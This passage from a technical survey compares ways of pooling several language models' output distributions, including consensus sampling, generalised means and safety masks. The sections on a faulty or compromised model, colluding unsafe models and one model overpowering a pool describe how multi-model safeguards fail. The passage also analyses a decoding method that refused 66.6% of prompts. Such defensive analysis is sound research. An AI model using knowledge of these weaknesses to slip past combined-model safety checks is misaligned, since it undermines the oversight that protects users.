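The abstention rate depends on how similar the models are, but the safety guarantee does not. If more than half of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues bound the abstention rate using the overlap among the safe models, which is the sum, over all responses, of the smallest probability any safe model assigns to each response. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^m$ after $m$ attempts. This bound falls below 1% at 44 attempts, where the safety guarantee limits risk to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

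An overlap of 0.2 may be optimistic for long responses, because slight differences in punctuation or phrasing between two harmless models can accumulate until their distributions barely overlap. A good model may reduce this effect by continuing whatever convention the text has already adopted, but Kalai and colleagues still regard lack of overlap as a central limitation.

They suggest building models so that their outputs overlap. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for the same small, trusted model, which would then write the response. The responses would be similar because the same model wrote them all, and the hints would supply knowledge that the small model lacks. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at one. This reduces abstention but makes the guarantee $2^L$ times weaker.

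*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) used simulations to measure how often consensus sampling abstains. It built the safe models' distributions from three small models' outputs on harmful requests, and altered these distributions to represent unsafe models. Consensus sampling abstained in about 72% of runs when the unsafe models were a minority, and in about 83% when they colluded.

The paper proposes a variant that never abstains. If every attempt fails, it returns one of the rejected responses, chosen by a further comparison of their probabilities. The share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model rose from 20% to 83% when unsafe models were a minority, and from 1% to 68% when they colluded.

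These figures count an abstention as a failure to deliver a safe model's response. The share of runs that ended with a response from an unsafe model also rose, from about 8% to 17% without collusion and from about 16% to 32% with it. The measure does not show how many responses were harmful, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless response that the safe models would also have given.

The variant's theoretical guarantee has a similar weakness. It adds a term equal to the risk of the fallback response times the probability of using it, which is the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but when ordinary consensus sampling abstains in 72% of runs, the variant uses its fallback just as often.

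## What experiments show about products, averages and the rules between them

When researchers combined language models on tasks with one right answer, logarithmic pools usually produced more correct responses than averages did. For classifiers scored by log loss, neither rule was consistently better. The tests, which also covered other generalised means, measured accuracy or predictive fit, not safety.

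### The generalised mean

A generalised mean raises each model's probability to a power τ, takes the weighted average, undoes the power and rescales:

$$p_\tau(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, p_i(t)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

At τ = 1 the formula gives the linear pool. It is undefined at τ = 0, but it approaches the logarithmic pool as τ approaches zero. The smallest probability dominates as τ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest dominates as τ rises towards plus infinity. The table gives equal weights to the helpfulness and safety models of the running example.

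| τ | Name | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "However" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.111 | 0.530 | 0.360 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (logarithmic pool) | 0.254 | 0.567 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (linear pool) | 0.455 | 0.475 | 0.070 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.054 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |

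As τ rises, "Sure" gains probability and "However" loses it. More than half of the total change in the probability of "Sure" happens between τ = 0 and τ = 1, so a developer who wants a rule between the two standard pools has a substantial range to choose from.

The number τ also sets how strongly one model can suppress a token. Suppose one of two equally weighted models gives a token probability zero. Before rescaling, the token keeps half of the other model's probability at τ = 1, a quarter at τ = 0.5, about a thousandth at τ = 0.1, and none at zero or below. Negative values of τ strengthen the suppression even when neither probability is exactly zero. The harmonic mean of two probabilities, for instance, is never more than twice the smaller one, whereas the geometric mean has no such limit.

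### What each average minimises

The logarithmic and linear pools minimise weighted KL divergences in opposite directions. Chan and colleagues extend this to the whole family with the α-divergence:

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1 - \sum_t q(t)^{\alpha}\,p(t)^{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

They prove that the distribution $q$ with the smallest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p_i)$ is the generalised mean with τ = 1 − α. To see why, consider a small change in $q(t)$. The weighted sum changes at a rate proportional to

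$$q(t)^{\alpha-1}\sum_i w_i\,p_i(t)^{1-\alpha}$$

At the minimum this rate must be the same for every token, because otherwise moving a little probability from one token to another would lower the sum. So $q(t)^{1-\alpha}$ must be proportional to $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(t)^{1-\alpha}$, and taking the root gives the generalised mean.

As α approaches one, the α-divergence becomes the KL divergence from the pool to a member, which gives the logarithmic pool. As α approaches zero, it becomes the KL divergence from a member to the pool, which gives the linear pool. At α = 0.5, the divergence is the same in both directions.

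At α = 2 the divergence is, up to a constant factor, the sum of $(q(t)-p(t))^2/p(t)$, and the minimiser is the harmonic mean. The divergence rises sharply when the pool gives probability to a token that a member almost excludes. If the pool gives "Sure" 0.25 and the safety model gives it 0.01, the token adds 5.76 to the sum, compared with 0.80 under the KL divergence.

Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ at or below zero consensus-seeking because they put probability only on outcomes that every model allows. Rules with τ above zero are coverage-seeking, since they keep every outcome that at least one model allows.

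### Accuracy on five text tasks

Chan and colleagues compared the minimum, the logarithmic pool, the linear pool and the maximum on text with a checkable answer. They call the logarithmic pool a product, although its exponents sum to one. They used three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). In most tests they combined a model with itself under two prompts.

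The tasks were to write data in JSON, sort words alphabetically, turn questions into database queries, solve school mathematics problems and answer multiple-choice questions. Each test used 100 examples and five random seeds. The score was expected accuracy, the total probability that the combined system assigns to correct responses.

The experiments used sequential Monte Carlo with ten partial texts, called particles, to approximate response-level pooling. For the logarithmic pool, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the normaliser at every step, so a particle loses weight wherever the two prompts lead to different predictions of what comes next.

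The table gives the results for Llama, in per cent, from the latest version of the paper.

| Task | Worse prompt | Better prompt | Minimum | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.9 | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries | 36.8 | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| JSON | 83.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School mathematics | 72.1 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
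| Multiple choice | 45.5 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

Across three models and five tasks, the logarithmic pool scored higher than the linear pool in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Compared with the better of the two prompts, the logarithmic pool was clearly ahead in eight comparisons and behind in seven, including all three on multiple-choice questions. The linear pool was clearly ahead of the better prompt only once. The minimum usually scored slightly higher than the logarithmic pool, though often by less than the margin of error.

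Chan and colleagues found that combining helps most when both prompts do moderately well on the same examples. If one prompt is much better, adding the other mostly hurts. On school mathematics, Qwen scored 84.8% with one prompt, 66.8% with the other and 77.2% with the logarithmic pool, so a developer who knew which prompt was better would have done better to use it alone.

### Why a linear pool cannot beat its best member

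The linear pool's weak results have a mathematical explanation. Under response-level pooling, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed its best member's accuracy.

The logarithmic pool has no such limit. Suppose two prompts each give the right answer a probability of 0.50. One gives two wrong answers 0.49 and 0.01, and the other reverses these figures. The linear pool leaves the right answer at 0.50. The logarithmic pool takes geometric means, which keep the right answer at 0.50 but reduce each wrong answer to 0.07. Rescaling these values to sum to one raises the right answer to 0.78. The right answer gains because the prompts favour different wrong answers.

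The same mechanism raised the probability of "Sure" when two models were both likely to refuse, but in different words. In tasks such as word sorting, the correct output is often a single string and wrong outputs vary. A refusal may have many acceptable wordings, so the good responses may be the ones that vary. Higher accuracy on word sorting is therefore weak evidence that the logarithmic pool will refuse more reliably.

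The equality also shows that one striking result is weak evidence about the pooling rule. On school mathematics with Phi-4, the two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, while the logarithmic pool scored 33.1% and the linear pool 3.9%. An exact linear pool of those two distributions would have scored about 10.4%, so some of the 29-point gap between the two pools must come from the sampling or the set-up.

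### Different models and more particles

The March 2026 version of the paper, which had three tasks and somewhat different figures, also reports the best results from combining two different models. On word sorting, Phi-4 and Llama together reached 41.1%, versus 38.6% for Llama alone. On database queries, Qwen and Llama reached 55.5%, versus 53.6% for Qwen alone. On the JSON task, the best pair scored 92.6%, below the 95.6% for Qwen alone. Each combined score is the highest among several rules and pairs, so it probably overstates what a developer would get by choosing a rule and pair in advance.

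Increasing the number of particles brings the sampled texts closer to the response-level pool, though the improvement levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles. For the minimum and the logarithmic pool, accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and then stay level beyond ten. With Phi-4 on word sorting, for example, the logarithmic pool's accuracy rose from 26.2% with token-level pooling to 28.5% with ten particles. For the linear pool and the maximum, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly as the approximation improved.

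Response-level pooling did not always score higher. In the March version, the best token-level rule scored 45.0% with Llama on word sorting, while the best response-level rule scored 42.3% with 10 particles and 42.7% with 25. This shows that a closer approximation need not produce a visible gain, though it doesn't show that token-level pooling is better, because the margins of error overlap. The prompt-intersection experiment with GPT-2 had suggested a much larger difference between the two levels.

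Using particles also takes longer. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per example, token-level pooling took 1.93 seconds, and pooling with ten particles took 4.62 seconds. Working in bytes took between 76 and 155 seconds.

### Which averages reliably improve log loss

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study the same family but score it by log loss. They prove that with equal weights and τ between 0 and 1, every outcome $t$ satisfies

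$$-\log p_\tau(t) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(-\log p_i(t)\big)$$

Within this range, the pool's loss is no higher than the members' average loss, whatever the outcome. Outside it, the inequality fails for some combinations of members and outcomes. Like Heskes's guarantee for the logarithmic pool, this one compares the pool's loss with the members' average loss, not with the best member's.

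The proof uses the fact that a generalised mean never falls as τ rises. When τ is at least zero, the mean before rescaling is at least the geometric mean, whose log loss is exactly the average of the members' log losses. When τ is at most one, the mean before rescaling is at most the arithmetic mean, so its values sum to no more than one and rescaling never lowers them. Both bounds hold when τ is between zero and one, so the log loss after rescaling is no higher than the members' average.

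In the running example, the minimum and the maximum can each give a token a higher loss than the members' average. The minimum gives "Sure" a probability of 0.091 after rescaling, for a loss of 2.398, while the members' average loss is 2.355. The models disagree sharply about "Sure", and the minimum takes the lower probability, which rescaling does not raise enough. For the maximum, the problem occurs with "However", to which both models give similar probabilities. The maximum keeps the large values for "Sure" and "Sorry", so the total before rescaling is 1.89. Dividing by this total lowers "However" to 0.048, for a loss of 3.045, while the members' average is 2.702.

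The paper illustrates the failure of the maximum with a counterexample in which two classifiers both give the correct label a probability of 0.90. The first gives the other two labels 0.03 and 0.07, and the second gives them 0.07 and 0.03. The largest values for the three labels are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.07, which sum to 1.04, so rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the correct label's probability to 0.865.

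Razafindralambo and colleagues then tested the rules on three classification tasks. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes. DermaMNIST has images of skin lesions in seven classes, with about two thirds of the images in one benign class. IMDb has film reviews to label as positive or negative. For each task, the researchers trained five groups of ten neural networks, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data.

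| Task | Best range of τ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | 0.6 to 1 |

Every value from zero to one gave a lower loss than the individual networks. Extreme values did worse, and the minimum rule had a higher loss than the individual networks. On CIFAR-100 the best values lay just above the range in which the theorem guarantees improvement on the average, so the theorem does not identify the best rule. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool was best on all three tasks.

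In a controlled test on CIFAR-100, Razafindralambo and colleagues made copies of one network and added noise to every logit except the correct label's, adjusting the probabilities so they still summed to one. The copies therefore gave nearly the same probability to the correct label but different probabilities to the wrong ones. The maximum now performed worst, as the counterexample predicts.

### Different scores favour different rules

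The minimum did very well in the text tasks and badly in the classification tests. One reason is that Chan and colleagues score the probability of a correct response, while Razafindralambo and colleagues score its logarithm. Log loss rises by the same amount when the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.02 to 0.01 as when it falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Expected accuracy falls by one percentage point in the first case and by 40 in the second.

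This difference alone can reverse a comparison between the logarithmic and linear pools. Suppose two equally weighted models answer two questions. Question A has two possible answers, and the models assign the right one probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01. On question B, both models assign the right answer a probability of 0.50 but favour different wrong answers, with the figures used above.

| Rule | Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Average probability | Average log loss |
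|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.740 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.232 | 0.781 | 0.506 | 0.855 |

The logarithmic pool has higher expected accuracy than the linear pool because it gains more on B than it loses on A. However, its log loss is worse because log loss heavily penalizes the low probability it gives on A.

Ten networks trained the same way on the same data also relate to one another differently than two prompts written to complement each other do. A classifier chooses one label, while a language model chooses a long sequence of tokens and can lose probability at each one. Razafindralambo and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Buchanan and colleagues in which the better rule varied between data sets, even with accuracy as the score. The logarithmic pool did best where some classes were rare.

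Neither log loss nor expected accuracy measures safety. A developer worried about rare harmful responses would want to measure how often they occur and how serious they are. Log loss is sensitive to small probabilities only when they are assigned to outcomes that occur in the test data. Expected accuracy treats every wrong answer alike, so a harmless spelling mistake counts as much as a dangerous instruction.

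### When averaging at every token damages long answers

Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) found in *When to Ensemble* that averaging next-token probabilities could help with short answers but seriously harm long ones. They tested UniTE with InternLM3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). At each step, UniTE takes the arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities for their most probable tokens. When the models answered general-knowledge questions directly, UniTE scored 69.4% and the better model alone scored 68.9%. When they reasoned step by step, UniTE scored 73.4% and the better model alone scored 76.9%.

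The main cause they identify is that the models split text into different tokens. Suppose the combined system starts the name "Sofia" with the token "So", but one model has a single token for the whole name. That model's training text rarely had the name split this way, so its next prediction may be nonsense. The error then becomes part of every model's input, and such errors accumulate in a long answer. Pairs of tested models with different tokenisers split only about 40 to 60% of 5,000 common English words in the same way.

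Their remedy, SAFE, combines the models only at selected tokens:

1. The strongest model drafts five tokens.
2. The other models check the whole draft in a single pass. They rule out positions where the preceding text ends in the middle of one of their own tokens.
3. They also skip any position where the drafted token would win anyway, either because every checking model ranks it first or because its average probability is above one half.
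4. At the first remaining position, the system replaces the drafted token with the token that has the highest average probability, and the strongest model continues from there.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the same pair of models, with step-by-step reasoning on all tasks.

| Task | Better single model | Averaging at every token | Averaging with SAFE | Tokens averaged with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
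| General knowledge (MMLU-redux) | 76.9 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 74.8 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.8 | 75.1 | 92.0 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning (Big-Bench Hard) | 82.3 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | 90.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 14.5 |

Most of SAFE's benefit comes from avoiding the losses that averaging causes. It recovers the 15 points that averaging loses on MATH500 and adds 2.6 more, but on the other tasks it is less than one point ahead of the better model. It did not always win with other pairs of models.

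Averaging can lower scores even when the models split words in nearly the same way. Yun and colleagues also paired Qwen2 with Llama 3.1, which split more than 99% of the common words identically. With this pair, averaging at every token raised the MATH500 score from 49.8% for the better model to 54.0%, but it still lowered the GSM8K score from 85.9% to 80.0%. Models tuned from one reference model normally share a tokeniser, so they avoid mismatched tokens, but whatever lowered the GSM8K score may still affect them.

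### A small comparison of the two means

Yun and colleagues directly compared arithmetic and geometric averaging once. When the highest average probability was below one half, they tried two ways of concentrating the distribution. One moved probability from longer tokens to a shorter token that was their prefix, and the other replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean.

| Rule at uncertain positions | MMLU-redux | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average |
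|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 77.5 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 81.9 |
| Arithmetic mean, probability moved to shorter tokens | 77.8 | 77.4 | 92.0 | 82.4 |
| Geometric mean | 78.3 | 77.6 | 92.3 | 82.7 |

The geometric mean did best on all three tasks, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' results, but its advantage over the plain arithmetic mean is small. One point on MATH500 is five problems, and the paper reports no margins of error for this comparison. The rules also differed only at the few positions where SAFE combined the models and no token had a clear majority.

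SAFE's shortcuts would need care in a system that relies on a safety model's veto. If every model ranks a token first, so does the logarithmic pool. But an average probability above one half guarantees this only for two equally weighted models. Suppose three models give "Sure" probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.001, and give the rest to "Sorry". The average for "Sure" is 0.53, so SAFE would keep it without combining the models. An equally weighted logarithmic pool would rank "Sorry" first, because the third model gives "Sure" such a low probability.

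### Helpfulness and harmlessness

None of these three studies isolates the effect of the pooling rule on models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chan et al. and Yun et al. measure accuracy, while Razafindralambo et al. measure log loss. *Defense via Consensus* tested a safety property, the transfer of hidden traits to a student model, but it compared a minimum with a median rather than a linear pool with a logarithmic one.

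A test of the pooling rule would use the same tuned models, prompts and sampling method throughout, and count harmful answers separately from needless refusals. It would also need to vary the weights, because the linear and logarithmic rules can differ in caution at the same weights. In the running example, a linear pool with a weight of about 0.73 on the safety model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.254, the same as the equally weighted logarithmic pool. The two pools still differ on "However", which has a probability of 0.079 in the linear pool and 0.179 in the logarithmic one. Comparing the rules at weights that make them equally likely to comply would show whether the logarithmic pool's extra "However" openings lead to careful partial answers or to harmful ones.

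## Which axioms suit objectives that concern safety

The theory of opinion pooling is about beliefs. Dietrich and List write about climate panels and juries that disagree on facts, and they leave conflicts of preference and interest to social choice theory. A tuned language model's probability for "Sorry" depends partly on how common such a reply is in ordinary text and partly on how strongly training rewarded refusing. The effect of that reward makes the distribution a policy, a rule for how to act, which is not true or false in the way a forecast is. An axiom that suits forecasts may therefore not apply to policies.

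This objection affects which axioms are desirable, but not which axioms a rule satisfies. Razo and Cohen therefore do not excuse their product rule's failure of external Bayesianity by arguing that the axiom was meant for other kinds of input.

### Separating the reward from the reference model

For an ideally tuned model, the two parts of a policy come apart. Rearranging the formula for such a model gives

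$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R_i(y) - \beta\log Z_i$$

The left-hand side compares the tuned model with its reference model and equals the reward up to a constant. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) averages this quantity over tokens to score candidate pieces of text for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

If log-probabilities partly express preferences, the logarithmic pool can be justified without treating them as evidence. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that welfare economics usually combines people's utilities by a weighted sum. Treating each model's log-probability as its utility and applying softmax to the weighted sum gives the logarithmic pool. The analogy is imperfect, because a common phrase has a high log-probability even if no reward favoured it. A weighted sum also assumes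 that one unit of utility means the same for every model.

### Epistemic and procedural grounds

Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic and procedural grounds for justifying a group's pooled opinion. On epistemic grounds, the opinion should reflect the evidence, so more competent members should get more weight. On procedural grounds, it should represent the members fairly, which may require equal weights. They conclude that linear pooling has only procedural support, while logarithmic pooling has epistemic support when members share their information and multiplicative pooling has it when each member has private information.

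Procedural grounds for an axiom, such as fairness, apply to policies only through the people whose wishes the models reflect, since nobody owes fairness to a model. For example, if a developer trains two models for helpfulness and one for safety, equal weights give helpfulness two thirds of the total only because the developer divided the training that way. Epistemic grounds apply to the part of a safety model that predicts what people would judge harmful, because that prediction can be wrong.

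*From Debate to Decision* (2026) gives a procedural defence of combining several language-model agents' answers in a linear pool, by proving that the pool satisfies anonymity and neutrality, among other properties. Anonymity means that swapping equally weighted agents changes nothing, and neutrality means that relabelling the answers changes only the labels. Both requirements are sensible for a multiple-choice question, but when the request is risky, a neutral pool treats a wrong refusal and a wrong compliance alike, although the second may do far more harm.

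The original axioms also need new justifications, and some lose theirs:

- **External Bayesianity.** The common factor is now usually an instruction, such as a penalty on medical dosages, and not a piece of news. Its effect should depend on who set it, not on how many models receive it or where an engineer implements it. That is a good reason to keep the axiom for rules that come from one authority. If separate teams add penalties for separate reasons, there are several instructions, and each should count.
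- **Unanimity.** When every objective favours the same mix of tones, there is no trade-off left to make, so the pool should return that mix. But if every model answers a forbidden request 1% of the time, unanimity requires the pool to do so too. Agreement between models tuned from one reference model may simply be a fault they all inherited.
- **Marginalisation.** A safety requirement concerns kinds of behaviour, and wording should not affect it. This supports the axiom for groupings that matter, such as refusing and complying, but not for every possible grouping.
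- **Veto.** A belief of zero is reasonable when a member knows that the outcome is false. In a policy, a zero is a prohibition, and its force depends on the authority behind it. That is no reason to give every model a veto.

The weaker form of marginalisation avoids the conflict with external Bayesianity. A decoder can apply the logarithmic pool twice, first to the totals for refusing and complying and then to the wordings within each group. This two-stage rule preserves any refusal rate that all the models share, and it satisfies unanimity. It also commutes with any common factor that is constant within each group, because such a factor does not affect the choice of wording, but it does not commute with a factor that penalises only one kind of refusal.

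### How the rules compare

The table assumes at least two models and, for rules that use weights, positive weights that sum to one. The rule in the last column gives each response the smallest probability that any model assigns to it and abstains with the remaining probability.

| Axiom | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product | Minimum with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External Bayesianity | Only if the weights change with the update | Yes | No, except for shared masks | No, even for shared masks |
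| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Only for flat distributions | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | Only with two outcomes | Only with two outcomes | No, but no group gets more than any model gives it |
| Veto | No | Yes, by an exact zero | Yes, by an exact zero | Yes, and the lost probability goes to abstention |

When models are combined by taking the minimum, the result can depend heavily on whether a mask is applied before or after. In the running example, the smallest probabilities for "Sorry" and "However" are both 0.05, so masking "Sure" afterwards leaves them equally likely. Masking and rescaling each model's distribution first gives minimums of 0.50 and 0.09, which makes "Sorry" 5.5 times as likely as "However". It also lowers the probability that the system abstains from 0.90 to 0.41.

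The minimum's partial failure of marginalisation is less worrying, because the error always favours abstaining. For the two models that refuse in different words, the minimum assigns 0.01 to each refusal, 0.09 to "Sure" and 0.89 to abstention. If the system displays a refusal whenever it abstains, it refuses with probability 0.91, as each model does.

These entries are mathematical facts, but they do not settle which rule to use. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) makes this point about the axiomatic literature in general, which describes the formal properties of rules, while the right rule still depends on how the numbers arose. For policies, it also depends on the developer's aim. Matching axioms to aims is a matter of judgement, so people who accept every theorem could still match them differently.

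### Trading off graded qualities

Tone, length and ordinary caution are matters of degree. A user may accept a slightly blunter answer if it is more useful, so a gain on one quality should be able to offset a loss on another. The logarithmic pool allows this because it adds weighted rewards. External Bayesianity and unanimity are the axioms that suit these objectives. Full marginalisation is worth giving up, though a developer should use the two-stage rule if differences in wording affect the refusal rate.

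However, the weights may not mean what the user thinks. In the running example, helpfulness training multiplies the reference odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" by 9, and safety training divides them by 180. On the logarithmic scale these are shifts of 2.2 and 5.2, so with equal weights the safety model accounts for about 70% of the total shift. With a safety weight of 0.30, the two shifts cancel and the pool returns the reference odds. Neither setting clearly matches what a user means by "equal importance".

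Karmakar and colleagues measured how unequal the scales of different objectives can be. Within a batch of candidates, the typical spread of scores was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculate that equal weights would give honesty about 9% of the influence. Their system divides each score by its spread. When they switched off all rescaling, a balanced measure of quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell most and safety barely changed, as expected from the spreads. The drop overstates the effect of unequal scales between objectives, because the test also removed a step that balances two other parts of the score. Even with rescaling, the correlation between the weight requested for an objective and the result was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

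A pool could use the same remedy. Let $s_i$ be the spread of $\log(p_i/p_{\text{ref}})$ over a fixed list of tokens, with each token counted equally. The rescaled pool is

$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(t)\prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_i(t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(t)}\right)^{w_i/s_i}$$

If the same factor multiplies every model's probabilities, including the reference model's, it cancels from every ratio and leaves the spreads unchanged, so the rule remains externally Bayesian. However, the rule no longer preserves unanimity among the tuned models. If they agree with one another but differ from the reference model, the rule generally exaggerates or shrinks the shared difference.

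The same experiments included the decoding method of Shi and colleagues, which combines tuned models at every token. It had the highest safety score, 0.991, but refused 66.6% of prompts and scored only 0.348 for quality. This poor result is weaker evidence against logarithmic pooling of safety objectives than it appears, because something other than the pooling rule must explain at least part of it. When all the weight is on helpfulness, both this method and parameter averaging should reduce to the helpfulness model alone, but their balanced scores at that setting were 0.494 and 0.688.

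### Enforcing a prohibition

A prohibition should not be traded off against other objectives. In a logarithmic pool, a large enough reward for helpfulness outweighs any finite penalty for harm. That trade-off is acceptable for tone but not for instructions on making a weapon. The component that enforces the prohibition therefore needs a veto that gives every forbidden output zero probability, whatever probabilities the other models assign. This rules out the unanimity axiom, since the ban must hold even if every model would break it. It also rules out anonymity, because one component has a special status, and neutrality, because one kind of outcome does.

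The resulting rule applies a mask outside the pool. The developer combines the other models in whatever way suits their objectives, sets the probabilities of forbidden responses to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

A mask is only as reliable as the method used to choose what to forbid. A safety model that gives a harmful response a low probability does not forbid it, and turning low probabilities into zeros requires a cut-off that will sometimes be wrong. These errors are serious because no other model can reverse them. A token-level ban also needs a forecast of where the response is heading, because the next token is often harmless by itself. For example, the word "First" may open a list of dangerous instructions.

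### Guarding against a faulty or compromised model

Here the developer does not know which model to distrust. Anonymity matters again because a rule cannot sensibly favour particular models when any of them might be the faulty one. The rule must also limit how much one model can influence the pooled distribution, whatever probabilities that model outputs.

A linear pool limits each model's influence to its weight. This limit is weak, because a compromised model among three equally weighted ones could still write a third of all responses. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, as shown by the earlier example in which one model outweighed two cautious ones with odds of a billion to one.

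The minimum with abstention, or its extension to the $s$ lowest probabilities in consensus sampling, makes the risk of the combined output depend on the risk of the safest models. It also discards answers that only one model would give, including the best ones. Kalai and colleagues accept this because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They give the example of a random-number generator that NIST, the American standards agency, adopted. It had looked like the most elegant option, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

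The weak point is the assumption that the models fail independently. Models tuned from one reference model overlap a great deal, which keeps abstention low, but they may have inherited the same fault. Models from unrelated developers are less likely to share a fault, but their wording may overlap so little that the system hardly ever answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that if most of the models give unsafe outputs, their median will too.

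A developer could accept some of the risk to get more answers. An appendix to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes a variant of consensus sampling that flips a coin after the last failed attempt, then either abstains or returns one of the rejected responses. A fair coin halves the abstention rate, but it does so by returning a rejected response in half of the cases where ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

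### Acting under doubt about which model is right

Two safety models may disagree because at least one has misjudged a request. If exactly one is right, and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one, the probability of harm is the weighted average of their estimates. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with a question about "Cambridge". A claim has probability 0.30 if the name refers to the English city and 0.80 if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim's probability is 0.55. Unanimity and marginalisation are reasonable in this setting, and they lead to the linear pool.

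Other kinds of disagreement call for other rules. Multiplication is normally the right rule for sources with independent evidence, but Tammet and colleagues show that this can change when the sources exaggerate. If two such sources share a prior of one half and each doubles its log-odds, each reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence supports only 4 to 1. The equally weighted logarithmic pool is then exactly right, because it halves the log-odds and so undoes the exaggeration. Their analysis covers only two sources and yes-or-no questions.

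They also prove that for two equally weighted reports, the average, the logarithmic pool and the product all fall on the same side of one half. A system that refuses whenever harm is more likely than not would therefore behave identically under all three. Safety thresholds are usually stricter. Suppose answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so that the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 0.10. If two models estimate that probability at 0.02 and 0.30, the rules disagree:

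| Rule | Pooled probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.160 | Refuse |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.086 | Answer |
| Product | 0.009 | Answer |

The linear pool is the most cautious rule for pooling the models' probabilities of harm, although it was the least cautious of the three for pooling their next-token probabilities for "Sure". One model's very low probability dominates a product in both cases, but a low probability for "Sure" meant that the model was unlikely to comply, while a low probability of harm means that it rates the danger as small.

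A linear pool applied directly to policies in effect picks one model at random. If a request is dangerous and the models differ on whether to answer it, the system would answer it in some runs and refuse it in others, although the same evidence should support the same decision each time. This is an argument for pooling the models' beliefs first and then choosing an action.

In practice, tuned models output probabilities only for words, not for harm. Dietrich and List mention supra-Bayesian pooling, which could help. In this approach, a hypothetical observer treats the members' distributions as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule. The observer must know how likely each combination of opinions is in each state of the world, and Dietrich and List doubt that such a model would be available in practice. A developer with many requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless is better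 placed, and could train a classifier to estimate the probability of harm from the models' outputs. But the people labelling the requests would have to decide what counts as harm. If two models differ over values rather than facts, a weight can represent the chance that one is right only after a further moral judgement.

### Letting safety suppress other models but not the reverse

A one-sided design aims to let the safety model suppress "Sure" without letting other models suppress "Sorry" in the same way. The simplest version removes the safety model from the pool and uses its output as the fixed function $g$ in the general externally Bayesian rule, with low values for risky tokens.

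Separating the roles this way avoids part of Dietrich's impossibility result. An instruction given to all the pooled models still counts once, and a penalty that only the safety component $g$ adds counts in full because $g$ has an exponent of one. However, the combined rule does not satisfy unanimity, since an instruction that reached both the models and $g$ would count twice.

A penalty alone does not protect refusals. Suppose one extreme model has pushed the pool to 0.98 for "Sure" and 0.02 for "Sorry", and $g$ is 0.1 for "Sure" and 1 for "Sorry". Multiplying by $g$ lowers "Sure" to 0.098, but rescaling raises it to 0.83 because "Sorry" had so little probability to begin with. If the decoder instead gives the missing 0.882 to a fixed refusal message, "Sure" stays at 0.098. This version is no longer externally Bayesian, because multiplying the pool by a later factor also changes how much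 probability goes to the message.

In a stricter hypothetical design, each token that does not open a refusal gets its probability under the pool or under the safety model, whichever is smaller. The remaining probability goes to refusing. With the helpfulness model as the only member of the pool, "Sure" gets 0.01, "However" gets 0.05 and refusing gets 0.94. The system always refuses at least as often as the safety model would alone, because the tokens that do not open a refusal never get more probability than the safety model gives them.

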